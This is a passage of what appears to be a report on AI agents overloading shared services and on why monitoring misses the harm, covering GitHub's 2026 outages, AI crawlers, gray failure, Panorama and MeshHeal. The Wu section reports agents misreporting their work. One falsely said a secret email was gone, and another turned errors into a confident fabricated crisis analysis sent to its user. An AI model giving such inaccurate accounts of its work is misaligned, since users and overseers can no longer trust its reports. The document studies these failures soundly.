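GitHub, which hosts code for a large share of the world's software projects, has published the most detailed evidence of agents adding load to a shared service. In October 2025, it started working to increase its capacity tenfold. By February 2026, it had concluded it needed to design for 30 times its current scale. GitHub (2026) attributed this mainly to a change in how people build software, and reported that agentic development had accelerated sharply since the second half of December 2025.

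GitHub's charts in April showed monthly peaks of 1.4 billion commits (saved sets of code changes) and 90 million merged pull requests (proposals to add changes to a project). GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) reports that those figures had risen to 2.9 billion and about 130 million. One pull request can involve code storage, permission checks, search, notifications, automated tests and several databases, so growth in pull requests adds load to many systems at once.

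These figures measure all activity. GitHub names agentic development as the main cause of growth, but doesn't report how many commits came from agents or what share of its servers' work they caused. It also attributes individual incidents to much more ordinary causes than agentic development.

| Date in 2026 | What started the incident | What made it worse or last longer |
|---|---|---|
| April 23 | A bug that produced incorrect merges | GitHub couldn't safely repair every project automatically |
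| April 27 | An overload of the search system, probably from a botnet | Other features depended on search |
| August 6 | A routine software update that briefly reduced capacity | Machines kept retrying jobs that were no longer valid |
| August 17 | A traffic peak and a component that failed to scale | A bug that made clients retry repeatedly |
| August 26 | A burst of events on an already busy database | No automatic limit on incoming work |

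On August 17, GitHub's traffic reached a new peak at one data center, and a helper program that handles a service's network connections reached its limit. GitHub's software should have started more copies, but its scaling rule monitored the main service, not the helper. Requests backed up, four load-balancing machines ran out of network capacity, and systems that check users' identities began to fail. About 20% of web and API requests failed at the peak, according to GitHub's status report, reproduced in Pulsetic's *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026).

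Most services had recovered by 16:36 UTC. But delayed replies had triggered a bug in VS Code, a code editor, that made it repeatedly request login tokens for GitHub's Copilot coding assistant. Traffic to the service that issues these tokens rose from its normal 7,000 to 9,000 requests a second to between 70,000 and 100,000. Engineers had to block the requests and let them back in gradually, and the service didn't recover fully until 21:02, almost four and a half hours after most others. The retries came from the editor bug rather than from agents deciding to try again. GitHub doesn't call the incident a metastable failure, but it closely fits the definition.

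The outage on August 26 affected GitHub Actions, which runs automated tests and other jobs when code changes. A burst of events during the daily peak pushed a shared database that was already near capacity "past its tipping point", according to GitHub's availability report for August 2026. Switching to a backup copy of the database helped only partly. Engineers then limited incoming work, but initially set the limit slightly too high. Once the database recovered, they raised the limit slowly to avoid overloading it again. The report attributes the outage to shared infrastructure that hadn't kept up with growth in Actions.

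Agents probably contributed to both August outages by helping use up spare capacity. The faulty scaling rule and the missing automatic limit then determined where GitHub failed and how badly. GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, similarly writes that growth explains the pressure on the company's systems but doesn't excuse the outages. Nothing GitHub has published connects either outage to a particular agent, and no single agent may be responsible if many each added a little load.

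### AI crawlers

A crawler is a program that downloads many web pages, for example to collect training data for an AI model. It normally follows links by fixed rules and doesn't perform a task for a user, so it isn't an agent as defined here. An agent that researches a question also downloads pages, and websites can't always tell the two apart. Crawlers are still relevant because more people have measured their effect on shared systems than the effect of agents.

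The bandwidth used to download images, video and other media from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has grown 50% since January 2024. The Star's *How AI scraper bots are putting Wikipedia under strain* (2025) attributes most of the increase to bots that collect data for AI. Bots of all kinds produce 65% of the foundation's most expensive traffic, according to its *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, but only about 35% of page views, according to a foundation post quoted in jsr6720's *Robots all the way down*. Per page view, bots therefore produce roughly three and a half times as much of this expensive traffic as people do.

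People tend to read the same popular pages, which Wikimedia keeps in caches around the world. Crawlers also request obscure pages, which usually have to come from its main data centers. Suppose a website receives 2,500 requests a second and its cache answers 90% of them. The database answers the other 250 and can handle up to 300. If a crawler then requests 100 uncached pages a second, total traffic rises by only 4%, but the database's load rises by 40% to 350, which is more than it can handle. An agent that looks up thousands of rarely used customer records could have the same effect.

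Smaller institutions have less spare capacity. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) surveyed repositories, which are online collections of research papers and data. According to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's summary, more than 90% of the 66 respondents had trouble with aggressive bots, often several times a week, and some repositories slowed down or went offline. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, a 2025 survey of cultural institutions, found that 39 of 43 had seen a recent increase in traffic, and 27 of those 39 blamed bots collecting AI training data. Few had been monitoring bot traffic, and many learned of the increase only when it took their collections offline.

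Institutions with a bot problem were probably more likely to answer, and they may sometimes be wrong about who sent the traffic. The surveys therefore can't establish how common the problem is across all libraries and archives, but they document real outages. GitHub's status report for August 17, 2026 adds a little evidence. It lists scraping attacks on GitHub's code downloads among the things that hampered recovery, but doesn't identify the scrapers or link them to AI.

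### Signs that come before total failure

A service usually changes in measurable ways before it stops working. Four measurements are especially useful for catching an overload early.

**Remaining headroom** is the difference between the load a service can handle and the load it currently receives. It can shrink for weeks before any request fails. The invented database has headroom of 20 requests a second, about 7% of its capacity, and works normally until something disturbs it. In February 2026, two popular applications accidentally began sending GitHub more than ten times as many read requests as before. The increase was gradual because people installed the new versions at different times, and GitHub lacked alarms detailed enough to reveal the problem.

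A team has to measure headroom at the component that will fail first, which is often hard to identify in advance. On August 17, that component was a small helper program whose limit the scaling rule ignored. If retries could double the load, the team also has to compare current load with a limit below full capacity. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining mathematical models, simulations and small test services to predict when a service is vulnerable.

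**Queue age** is how long the oldest unanswered request has been waiting. It rises before errors do, because a request doesn't fail until its client gives up. If the invented database received 310 requests a second instead of 280, its queue would grow by 10 a second. Waiting times would take 30 seconds to reach one second, and every request would succeed during that time.

A similar delay occurred in a peak-load test at Twitter that Huang and colleagues studied. The number of unfinished requests jumped at about the 48-minute mark, while the success rate fell more gradually. Engineers started cutting traffic at about 83 minutes, after an alarm based on the success rate. They eventually reduced the load to more than 20% below its pre-peak level, but the number of unfinished requests was still over 50% higher than before the peak. The extra requests filled memory, and cleaning up memory took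 processing power away from answering them. The success rate kept falling, and the service recovered only after a restart.

**Retry share** is the proportion of requests that repeat an earlier attempt. It can rise without users noticing, because most retries succeed. In August 2025, retries hid connection failures in GitHub's search system until queued retries overwhelmed the system, according to GitHub (2025).

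In an example from Google, a server that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100. It rejects 100, which return a second later as retries on top of the next 10,100. It then rejects 200, then 300, and the number keeps growing. If this continued for a minute, retries would rise from 1% of requests to 37%, but the server would still complete 10,000 a second. Google cautions that engineers can mistake a high retry rate for only a symptom of the overload when it is making the overload worse. Hosts also need clients to label their retries, but an agent that rewrites its query after a timeout sends what looks like a new request.

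**The share of received requests that result in useful completed work** starts to fall when the first requests are wasted. In Google's example, it drops from 98% to 62% during the same minute. In the MongoDB test that didn't recover, it ended at about 3%, or roughly 600 successes from 20,000 attempts. Counting only completed requests could miss the problem in both invented cases, because the server is as busy as ever.

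The server may also count an answer as a success even though the client stopped waiting for it. In the two-second pause example, the database would report 300 successful answers a second while its clients received none in time. The clients therefore have to count the answers that arrive in time, or send the server their time limits. Totals can also hide failures. In August 2026, GitHub began measuring merges, reviews and comments separately because heavy read traffic could mask failing writes.

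## Why the agent's success and health signals miss the damage

After its two-second pause, the hypothetical database answered 300 requests a second, but every answer came too late to be useful. A health check that tested only whether the database was running and answering queries would have passed. Engineers call this a gray failure, a partial failure that a system's users notice but its health checks don't detect.

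### Gray failure

Peng Huang and colleagues defined the term "gray failure" in 2017, drawing on incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud. According to *Gray failure* (Colyer, 2017), a summary of their paper, a system has a gray failure when at least one application using it detects that it is unhealthy while the system's own monitor reports it as healthy. They call this mismatch differential observability.

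The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020) explains the simplest case. A program handles requests in one thread and sends heartbeats, regular signals that it is running, from another. If a bug stops the first thread, the heartbeats continue and the monitor shows the service as healthy even though it no longer handles requests. Similarly, some virtual machines on Azure had severe network problems, but the monitor still received their heartbeats through a helper program that communicated with them locally on the same physical machine. Nobody started a repair until a user complained.

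There are four combinations of what the monitor reports and what users notice:

| | Users notice no fault | Users notice a fault |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor reports no fault | Normal operation | Gray failure |
| Monitor reports a fault | Masked failure or false alarm | Detected failure |

*Fix Gray Failures Fast Using Automation and Route 53 ARC Zonal Shift*, by the Amazon employee BuilderFred (2023), calls the lower-left combination an over-reaction, but the monitor may be right. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) describes a major GitHub failure that operators began investigating at 4:06 UTC one morning in 2020. Users didn't complain until they started work hours later, because it was too early in Europe and too late in the United States.

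A fault can move between these combinations. For example, a program with a memory leak keeps taking memory without releasing it. The program works normally at first, then becomes slow enough for users to notice, but the monitor may report nothing until the program crashes.

*Paper review. Gray Failure* (Demirbas, 2019) objects that the concept of gray failure adds little. If engineers had fully defined healthy behavior, they would have built a check for it, so a gray failure is just a gap in the definition. Peng Huang and colleagues had argued that a shared cloud system can't practically track how every application uses it. They proposed combining observations from many parts of a system, and Huang, Guo and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection*.

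Both arguments apply to agents. A team could include billing's latency in its definition of a healthy agent run, but only if the team knows that billing shares the database. On a large shared system, perhaps nobody has a full list of the neighbors.

### Three good signals and a slow billing service

On the day of the backlog, the record-cleaning agent scores 99% on its task and reports that it has finished the backlog. The host's uptime check runs a trivial query once a minute and gets an answer in 5 milliseconds. The check connects directly to the database instead of through the shared connection pool, so it never waits in the queue that delays billing.

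All three signals are accurate, but none of them measures billing, where p99 latency is 1,400 milliseconds. Three good signals are therefore no better evidence about billing than one, even though their agreement can look like independent confirmation that nothing is wrong.

Unlike in most of the Azure cases, no component is faulty here, so an engineer who looks for a broken part won't find one and may then blame the wrong team. On Azure, a storage or network fault could crash a virtual machine, and the monitor would record the crash as a failure of the machine itself. Teams responsible for different subsystems sometimes blamed one another because nobody had clear evidence of the cause.

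### What the task score leaves out

Checking every cleaned record by hand would make the agent's 99% score more trustworthy, but it would not show whether billing was harmed. The agent's metrics can even make the more harmful set-up look clearly better. If the team compares 3 workers with 15, it may find that accuracy is the same and that the 15 workers clear the backlog several times sooner.

### Damage that starts after the run

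A team usually scores a run when it ends, but some damage starts later. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes an example from a personal assistant built on OpenClaw. After handling an alert, the agent wrote "task complete" notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. It was using the file for scratch notes, but the runtime (the software that keeps the agent and its scheduled jobs running) reserved that name for a control file.

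Any text in the file switched on a mode in which the model answers with a fixed code if nothing needs attention. Another program removes that code from outgoing messages, so the user saw no replies to their messages for the next 13 hours, even though every component was working as designed.

A check of whether the agent had handled the alert would have passed, because the damage came from the agent's note about finishing. Checking again an hour later would have caught this damage, but not a wrongly merged customer record that doesn't show up until next month's invoices. No single waiting period suits every kind of harm, and most teams will want a score the same day.

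### Averages and small neighbors

Averages can hide short bursts over time and harm to a single neighbor among many clients. AWS's *Gray failures*, part of Amazon's guidance for its cloud customers, describes three applications that use the same system, with average latencies of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. The overall average is 53, and the system raises an alarm if it goes above 60. When the first application's latency rises 40% to 70 milliseconds, which may exceed its time limit, the overall average rises only to 59.7 and the system raises no alarm.

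The problem gets worse as the number of neighbors grows. With three applications, the first would trigger the alarm at just above 71 milliseconds. With 30 applications that normally average 53 milliseconds each, a single application would have to exceed 263 milliseconds, about five times its normal latency, to trigger it.

These calculations give every application equal weight. Hosts usually average over requests, so a neighbor that sends few requests affects the average even less. The p99 can miss a small neighbor too. If a payroll service sends 0.5% of a database's queries and every one slows to ten seconds, they all fall within the slowest 1%. The database's p99 can still be the latency of another client's ordinary query, even though payroll has effectively stopped.

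### Retries and lost error messages

Suppose an overloaded database refuses 20% of attempts at random, and each client makes up to three attempts per request. A request fails only if all three attempts fail, which happens 0.8% of the time (0.2³). The clients' dashboards show 99.2% success, even though a fifth of all attempts fail and retries add 24% to the traffic the database receives.

The agent's operator sees even less if the log records only how each task ended. Demirbas recommends that software record every error it works around. Otherwise a system can gradually get worse while everyone gets used to it.

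An error message may no longer include the cause by the time it reaches a person. In Wu's runtime, daytime jobs used up the free quota of a backup model provider, so an evening job that wrote a digest for the user failed two days in a row. The provider's reply gave the reason, but the first program wrapped it in a "502 Bad Gateway" error. The second program didn't read the details, and the third passed on little more than the code.

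This is the shared-quota problem on a small scale. The daytime jobs had done their work by using quota the evening job needed, and there was no mention of a quota in the only alert.

### When the report itself is wrong

Agents also describe their work incorrectly, as Ash did when it reported that a secret email was gone. Wu documents a nightly job that collected material from about 290 notes and had a model look for connections. A malformed character broke a request, and the resulting error messages ended up where the collected material should have been. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that never happened, and the runtime sent it to the user as a routine digest.

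Wu calls this kind of failure "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into believable false output. In this case, the output attributed a local bug to an outside company, which is especially unhelpful to an investigator.

A false report can come from ordinary code as well as from a model. When the model call in a weekly review job failed, a simple backup script filled the review with leftover headings. The job's status file still recorded that the model had done the work, because the code wrote that value every time.

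More truthful agents would help in some of these cases, but not in the billing case. The record-cleaning agent has no information about billing's latency, so even a completely honest report would leave it out.

### Twenty-two silent failures in one agent runtime

Wu recorded 22 silent failures in this runtime between April 9 and June 2, 2026. The system runs about 40 scheduled jobs on one Mac and can use eight model providers. Its developers had written 4,286 automated tests and 827 other checks on its configuration and behavior. Wu included only failures that reached the live system, continued for some time while every automated indicator looked healthy, and later received a full written analysis.

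| Class of failure | Incidents | Example | Time unnoticed, for the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quirk of the operating system or platform | 1, plus 6 smaller events | A text tool rejected an invalid character and stopped a monitoring script | Hours to weeks |
| Wrong assumption about the set-up | 4 | A program looked for a file in the wrong places and ran without a filter for five days | Days |
| Lost or diluted error | 5 | The evening digest's quota error lost its explanation | Hours to days |
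| Invented content | 4 | Error messages became an analysis of a false crisis | Hours to days |
| Missed operational step or blocked diagnostic tool | 8 | Backups to an external drive failed | Up to 60 days |

A person reading the system's output discovered roughly 70% of the failures, for example when a digest seemed shallow or never arrived. Wu gives no exact shares for the rest. Some appeared only when code that had worked in development ran on the real machine, and the system's checks on its own monitoring found others. The automated tests found almost none, partly because the study excluded failures that they caught.

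The failed backups took longest to find because macOS was blocking both the scheduled jobs and the operators' diagnostic tools from accessing the external drive. The tools returned empty results, which the diagnosis recorded as normal. The operators ruled out six other explanations before they found the cause in the macOS audit log. An engineer could similarly mistake blank columns in PostgreSQL's list of other users' sessions for normal output.

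Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks already in place could have caught them. None could have done so fully, and two could have given a partial warning. In 12 cases, the checks didn't cover that type of problem. The checks added afterward would catch 13 of the 15 if they happened again. This supports Demirbas's view that the gap lies in the definition of healthy behavior, but it also suggests that people mostly learn what to include in that definition after something goes wrong.

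The study covers one runtime and selects for silent failures, so it can't establish what share of all agent failures are silent. It also excludes undiscovered failures, some of which may already have lasted more than 60 days. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without an independent reviewer, and Claude had also helped build the system and write the paper.

Most of these failures also harmed the agent's own user, who was its operator. Wu could notice a bad digest and fix the program that produced it. By contrast, the billing team never reads the record-cleaning agent's output, and the agent's operator never waits for an invoice. When the people harmed are not the people who run the agent, reading the output will probably catch much less of the harm.

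### How often cloud monitors miss incidents

Large cloud companies have far more monitoring than a personal assistant does. *Detection Is Better Than Cure* (Ganatra, Parayil and colleagues, 2023) studied incidents in 2022 at more than 300 Microsoft services and found that automated monitors had detected 96.7% of them. This high rate covers only incidents that a monitor or a person reported, so a slowdown that neither reported doesn't lower it.

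Incidents that monitors missed and customers reported took about 10.7 times as long to detect, on average, as those that monitors caught, and about 3.75 times as long to bring under control.

To find out why monitors miss incidents, Ganatra and colleagues examined 579 repairs that engineers made to monitoring after serious incidents. In 40% of cases, the necessary measurements existed but no monitor used them to raise an alert. In another 18%, a measurement was missing or inadequate. Alert rules were wrong in 13%, for instance because a threshold was too high, and existing monitors covered too little in 10%. Bugs in the monitors accounted for 6%. The rest mostly concerned documentation or turned out to be irrelevant. About 27% of the incidents behind these repairs led to outages.

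Engineers needed more than a better uptime check to fill most of the gaps. Of the new monitors they added, 45% tested behavior specific to one service, and 29% checked general health, such as availability or latency. Only 11% tracked capacity, which the record-cleaning agent used up.

Monitors appear to miss more in newer kinds of services. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in its other services. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of software. Users often had to report bad model output. The two Microsoft studies selected incidents differently, so their figures for ordinary services aren't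 directly comparable. The generative AI study covered services that host models, not agents that act on other systems.

*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) found a higher share in a smaller sample of AI failures. In 19 of 36 public incidents (53%), no monitoring alert fired, and people discovered the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user complaint. The sample includes only incidents with documented harm, so the percentage doesn't apply to AI failures in general.

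Even working monitors can also be slow or incomplete. On April 13, 2026, GitHub took about 53 minutes to detect a fault in its website-hosting service that caused roughly 17.5 million failed requests. It blamed the delay on a gap in its alerts and the gradual rise in errors. On April 27, its monitoring detected failing searches within six minutes but had not flagged the cause as a risk. In its fuller account, GitHub attributes the overload to scraping traffic from more than 600,000 addresses. Engineers discovered this traffic only while fixing the problem.

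### GitHub's faulty merges

GitHub's merge queue adds pull requests to a project in order. Starting on April 23, 2026, a bug in the queue let later merges remove changes that earlier ones had added. It affected groups of two or more pull requests in projects that used squash merging, which combines each pull request's commits into one. The bug occurred because GitHub's software started from the wrong reference point.

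According to GitHub, the bug affected 2,092 pull requests in 658 projects. GitHub traced it to a change in its own software, not to an agent. The company reported no data loss because every commit remained in storage. A check for missing commits would therefore have passed, even though the main version of each affected project was wrong.

GitHub's monitoring didn't catch the bug. In its analysis that day, the company acknowledged that affected customers had alerted it, the technology news site The Stack reported. GitHub's chief operating officer, Kyle Daigle, called the bug an edge case that the company's tests didn't cover.

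The first wrong merges happened at 16:05 UTC. GitHub's *Incident with Pull Requests* (2026) shows that the company announced an investigation into "degraded performance" at 19:50, although nothing was slow. It had identified the cause by 19:58, eight minutes later, and the faulty merges stopped at 20:43. About four fifths of the period of faulty merges had passed before the first public notice.

An alarm on the number of merges would probably not have helped. The affected pull requests counted as successful merges, and they made up roughly 0.4% of those merged during the incident, at GitHub's peak rate that spring of about 90 million a month.

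An unrelated fault in the system that looks up network addresses had begun two minutes before the faulty merges. It caused errors or delays in 5–7% of GitHub's traffic, and the company opened an incident within nine minutes. But errors don't guarantee a quick response. A week earlier, about 40% of attempts to start GitHub's online coding environments had failed, and the company took more than five and a half hours to open an incident.

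Customers could recognize the faulty merges because they knew what their code should contain. GitHub's systems had no record of that, so a merge that erased a colleague's work looked the same as any other completed merge.

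## Measuring harm at the affected system

GitHub's customers noticed the faulty merges without knowing what had caused them. Similarly, a host or a neighbor can detect external harm by measuring its own service, even if it doesn't know that an agent is running. These measurements show that somebody is being harmed, but usually not who is responsible.

### Latency and errors for each client

A host can start by recording response times and failures separately for each client. The slow payroll queries hidden by the database's overall p99 would then show up in payroll's own p99, which is ten seconds.

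The overall share of requests that succeed gives heavy users far more weight than light users. *Meaningful Availability* (Hauer, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2020) reports that the most active users of Google's office products, such as Gmail, are 1,000 times as active as the least active, so they count 1,000 times as much. Clients also behave differently during an outage. People give up, so fewer failures are counted, while programs may retry and add more.

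Hauer and colleagues instead calculate uptime for each user. After a successful request, the time until that user's next request counts as uptime. After a failed request, it counts as downtime. The calculation ignores long gaps, which for Gmail means more than 30 minutes. It then adds up the times for all users:

user-uptime = total uptime ÷ (total uptime + total downtime)

Suppose an agent sends a database 99,000 successful requests in an hour. Billing sends 1,000, evenly spaced, and all those sent during one half-hour fail. The overall success rate is 99.5%. But the agent has 60 minutes of uptime and billing has 30, so user-uptime is 90 ÷ 120, or 75%. The two figures can also differ for a single user. Mukherji (2021), an engineer at Pinterest, gives an example in which two of three requests succeed but uptime is 25%, because most of the time passes after the failed request.

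Google suggests that a service that promises to answer within one second should count any slower reply as an error. Under that rule, the 2% of billing's requests that wait an extra 1,200 milliseconds would all be errors. Google also advises measuring the latency of failed requests separately, because requests that fail immediately make the average latency look better.

A host can also compare each client with that client's own history. During an incident on August 20, 2026, GitHub found at least 54 organizations whose agent tasks showed results much later than normal for them. The tasks had finished, so a measure of completed work would not have shown the problem.

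Per-client figures are accurate only if the host identifies clients correctly. If billing and the agent share an account, they appear as one client. One client can also look like many, as in GitHub's search outage of April 27, when a single scraper used over 600,000 addresses. According to GitHub, this traffic made up 30% of the day's searches and arrived within four hours. A list of the busiest addresses might have shown nothing unusual, but the requests all carried matching information about who was making them, and grouping them by that information would have revealed one very large client.

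Several clients can also harm one user. Hauer and colleagues investigated the case of a Gmail user who had given many outside services access to the account. Each service kept making extremely large requests, and together they accidentally made the account unusable. Hauer and colleagues consider it unreasonable to call this a Gmail outage, but a person who connects several agents to one mailbox could easily have the same problem.

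Operators of neighboring systems should rely on their own measurements rather than the host's published uptime. GitHub says, for example, that incidents classed as "Degraded Performance" don't lower the uptime percentage on its status page.

### Time spent waiting

A request can be slow because it needs a lot of work or because it is waiting for somebody else's work to finish. Recording the wait separately helps the host tell these apart. The host can measure waiting using the connection pool's count of waiting clients, the database's list of blocked sessions and, for a job queue, the age of the oldest job.

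On April 9, 2026, users waited up to 54 minutes for GitHub's Copilot coding agent to start, compared with the usual 15 to 40 seconds. A bug had applied a rate limit to all users instead of only the installation that triggered it. GitHub detected the problem within 15 minutes.

According to InfoQ (2024), Netflix continuously measures how long each container's programs wait for a processor when they are ready to run. The measurement adds little load, so Netflix can leave it on, whereas engineers often start heavier analysis tools only after a problem has occurred.

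A long wait doesn't prove that a neighbor is at fault, because a container also has to wait when it has used up its own processor allowance. Netflix warns, in a passage quoted by sysdesign-wiki, that an engineer who looks only at waiting time might blame other containers for this. The host therefore needs to check each container's allowance too. Even then, Chugh points out in *Who Ran While You Waited?* that Linux's usual counters measure the program that waited and don't record which program ran instead.

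### Saturation

Gregg (2017) recommends checking utilization, saturation and errors for every resource. Gregg uses "saturation" more narrowly than Google does, to mean work that is already waiting. A pool with 92 of its 100 connections in use has high utilization, but isn't saturated in Gregg's sense until a client has to queue.

A host can measure how full a resource is to get a warning before anyone is harmed. In August 2026, GitHub found room to move a third of its Actions jobs off a crowded group of machines. Peak processor use in that group's cache fell from 98% to 80%, which GitHub estimated would allow another three months of growth.

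Google suggests reading processor use every second, counting how many readings fall into each 5% range, and storing only those counts once a minute. This preserves evidence of short bursts that a one-minute average would hide.

Hosts can also overlook a resource entirely. Containers on the same machine compete for memory bandwidth and the processor's caches. According to the DevConf.US talk *The Missing Metrics* (2025), this competition can make responses 5 to 14 times slower even when every container stays within its processor and memory limits, and existing monitoring tools don't collect the measurements needed to detect it.

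### Test requests

A host can send its own requests and time the answers, provided the requests take the same route as a neighbor's. In the running example, the uptime check bypassed the shared pool, but a small query sent through the pool would sometimes have waited as billing did.

Good tests also cover more than one operation. *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019) describes Kaleidoscope, a tool that tests a storage system by creating, reading, writing and deleting files as its users do. It runs these tests from several places and uses them to help distinguish a broken component from a working one that users are competing for.

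On April 1, 2026, GitHub's code search failed completely for over two hours. When it resumed at 17:00 UTC, its results were missing changes made since about 07:00. A test that searched for old code would have passed despite the missing changes. A better test would have added a new phrase to a project and then searched for it.

Tests are poor at finding occasional delays. If 2% of requests are slow and the host sends one test a minute, it needs 35 minutes for a better-than-even chance of at least one slow result (1 − 0.98³⁵ ≈ 51%). Testing every second would cut this to 35 seconds but add load to the pool. Hauer and colleagues report that Google spent years trying to imitate real use of its office products with artificial requests and never fully succeeded. For example, searching a few documents takes very different work from searching millions. Their uptime measure therefore uses people's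 own requests.

### Rules that data must satisfy

Timing measurements can't detect a wrongly merged customer. To do that, the host needs invariants, which are rules that stay true through every legitimate change. For example, when the record-cleaning agent merges duplicates, the total amount that customers owe should stay the same. The number of customers should fall by the number of records the agent merged away, and every invoice should still belong to an existing customer.

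If the mother named Maria Lopez owes $120 and the daughter with the same name owes $80, their merged record should show a balance of $200. An agent that kept only the mother's balance would break the rule by $80, and a nightly check would find the missing money. But if the agent added the balances correctly, the merged record would satisfy all three rules even though it combined two different people.

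A rule about dates of birth could find this mistake, but only if it checks the original records, because the agent may have discarded one of the dates. People can also review a random sample of merges. If there are 4,000 merges a day and 0.5% are wrong, a person who checks 100 a day has a 39% chance of finding at least one mistake on the first day and a 92% chance within five days. Waiting for next month's payments would take much longer.

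GitHub's faulty merges broke the fairly simple rule that merging a pull request should change only what its author proposed. The Stack reported that after the incident, GitHub promised more tests that check the contents of merged code before it releases new software. Those tests should help prevent similar bugs in GitHub's own code, but a host whose agents write data every day also needs to check the live data.

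Rules can also detect missing work. On April 20, 2026, GitHub failed to start automatic code scans on new pull requests, and new issues didn't appear on project boards. Comparing the number of new pull requests with the number of scans would have revealed the missing scans. GitHub opened an incident three hours after the problem began and has since been improving its monitoring for sudden drops in such events.

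A database can check changes only against rules that somebody has already thought of. It can apply some of these rules before it saves a change, which prevents the damage. Rules that compare many records usually have to run later, and by then other systems may have copied the mistake.

### Panorama's reports from callers

When a program gets an error from a database, it typically retries, uses an older copy of the data or writes a line in its own log. Other programs that use the database get no information about the error. Panorama, which Peng Huang and colleagues built in 2018, collects evidence of such errors from the programs that encounter them while the system is running, and combines it.

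1. Before the software runs, Panorama's analysis tool searches the source code for places where one component calls another. A component can be a process or a single thread within it. The tool adds code there to report how each call went.
2. When a call fails, the caller deals with the error as usual and also reports an observation. This contains the time, the caller, the component it called, how healthy that component seemed and what the caller was trying to do. Callers report successes too, grouped together to save work.
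3. A store beside each process keeps the latest observations and exchanges them with other stores that have an interest in the same component. Old observations expire.
4. Panorama sorts the observations by caller and by type of operation. It treats a caller's experience of an operation as bad if the latest observation was bad, or if good ones don't form a majority of those it considers. It then takes a majority vote among the callers to reach a verdict.

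Using only the latest observation would make an unreliable component look healthy whenever its last call succeeded. Treating any bad observation as proof of a fault would let one faulty caller make a healthy component look unhealthy.

Failures are harder to detect when requests go through a queue. In one failure of ZooKeeper, a program that helps servers coordinate, a corrupted message stopped the thread that handled requests. Callers were adding their requests to a queue with room for more than two billion, so every call still appeared to succeed, and the first version of Panorama reported no failure. Huang and colleagues then changed Panorama to mark such requests as pending until there is evidence that the work was completed, and to treat too many pending requests as a sign of failure. Similarly, when an agent adds a job to a queue and reports it as done, the report does not show that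 the job was completed.

Huang and colleagues tested Panorama on 20 machines with four widely used systems, and reproduced 15 gray failures that had occurred in real use. Panorama detected all 15, each within 7 seconds and most within 3. Between them, the systems' built-in detectors and two others detected only one of the failures within five minutes, and that took 86 seconds.

False alarms were rare. During 25 hours of normal operation, Panorama produced 797,219 verdicts, of which 705 were unhealthy, all in the first 22 seconds while the system was starting. Panorama slowed the tested systems by less than 3%.

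The researchers chose failures they already knew about, each of which had seriously disrupted a service, for example by making every write fail. The experiment therefore doesn't show what share of unknown failures Panorama would find. Panorama would probably miss billing's slowdown, because billing's requests succeed after a delay and produce an error only if billing sets a short time limit.

Majority voting is also risky when one client has many copies. Suppose billing runs four processes and each of the agent's 15 workers counts as a separate caller. All four billing processes could report the pool as unhealthy and still be outvoted 15 to 4. Huang and colleagues observed the opposite mistake, in which many overloaded callers reported that a healthy ZooKeeper server was failing. Giving each organization or service one vote might help, but Panorama assumes that all components belong to one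 organization and trust one another, which a public host can't assume about its clients.

*Deepview* describes a related tool that has worked outside the laboratory, on Microsoft Azure. It combines data on the failures of many virtual disks to locate the part that caused them. The tool reduced detection time to under 10 minutes and revealed gray failures in storage. Because it starts from disks that have failed, these results aren't evidence that the same method would find a modest slowdown.

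### MeshHeal's agents that review one another

*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to groups of AI agents. The agents look for neighbors that still reply normally but have become worse at solving tasks.

The main experiment used six agents and questions from three benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and academic knowledge. Each task needed two abilities, and no agent had both, so the agents had to pass work along. After 252 tasks, the researchers switched two agents from a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, to the much weaker Llama 3.2 1B. The agents kept their names, stated abilities and connections, and the group then did another 252 tasks.

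In MeshHeal, a neighboring agent with the right ability reviews each piece of work. The agent scores the work three times from 0 to 1, and MeshHeal uses the median. If the median is 0.40 or less, or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers discuss the work and can replace it.

MeshHeal also looks for a lasting decline. It subtracts the agent's score from the average of healthy neighbors on the same type of task, then averages the last eight differences. To judge whether this shortfall is unusual, it calculates:

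z = (agent's shortfall − median shortfall of healthy neighbors) ÷ their normal spread

The spread can't go below 0.10, so tiny differences don't trigger the detector. If an agent's average shortfall is 0.6, its neighbors' median is zero and the spread is 0.10, then z is 0.6 / 0.10, or 6. An agent loses ordinary work after two consecutive z values of at least 2, but it still gets occasional test tasks so that it can return if it improves.

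With two agents degraded, MeshHeal answered 83.9% of questions correctly, compared with 80.7% for Symphony, the best of the other methods. It used about 51,000 tokens per task, while Symphony used 115,000. In a separate test where the two agents degraded at different times, MeshHeal took an average of 8 tasks to exclude one and 12.4 to exclude the other. After the researchers restored the strong model, each agent needed about 45 tasks to return to normal work. In simulated networks of up to 576 agents, where a third of the agents were degraded, MeshHeal excluded all the degraded ones.

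With one pair of models, a fixed cutoff wrongly excluded all four healthy agents, while MeshHeal's measure, which compares agents with their neighbors, excluded none of them.

The main test made degradation easy to recognize. In a check of the reviews, healthy agents averaged 0.89 and degraded ones 0.08. MeshHeal also found both degraded agents when the weak model was somewhat better, but a real agent might decline more gradually or only on certain tasks.

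A more basic limit is that MeshHeal measures the quality of answers, not the load on shared systems. The record-cleaning agent would get excellent reviews even while it slowed billing down. If a busy database made all the agents worse at once, comparing them might show no difference. Reviewing also uses resources. The simplest method in the comparison needed only 15,000 tokens a task, though it was far less accurate. To find out whether agents can detect external harm, researchers would need to test them on neighbors that give good answers while damaging another service.

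### GitHub's monitoring changes in August 2026

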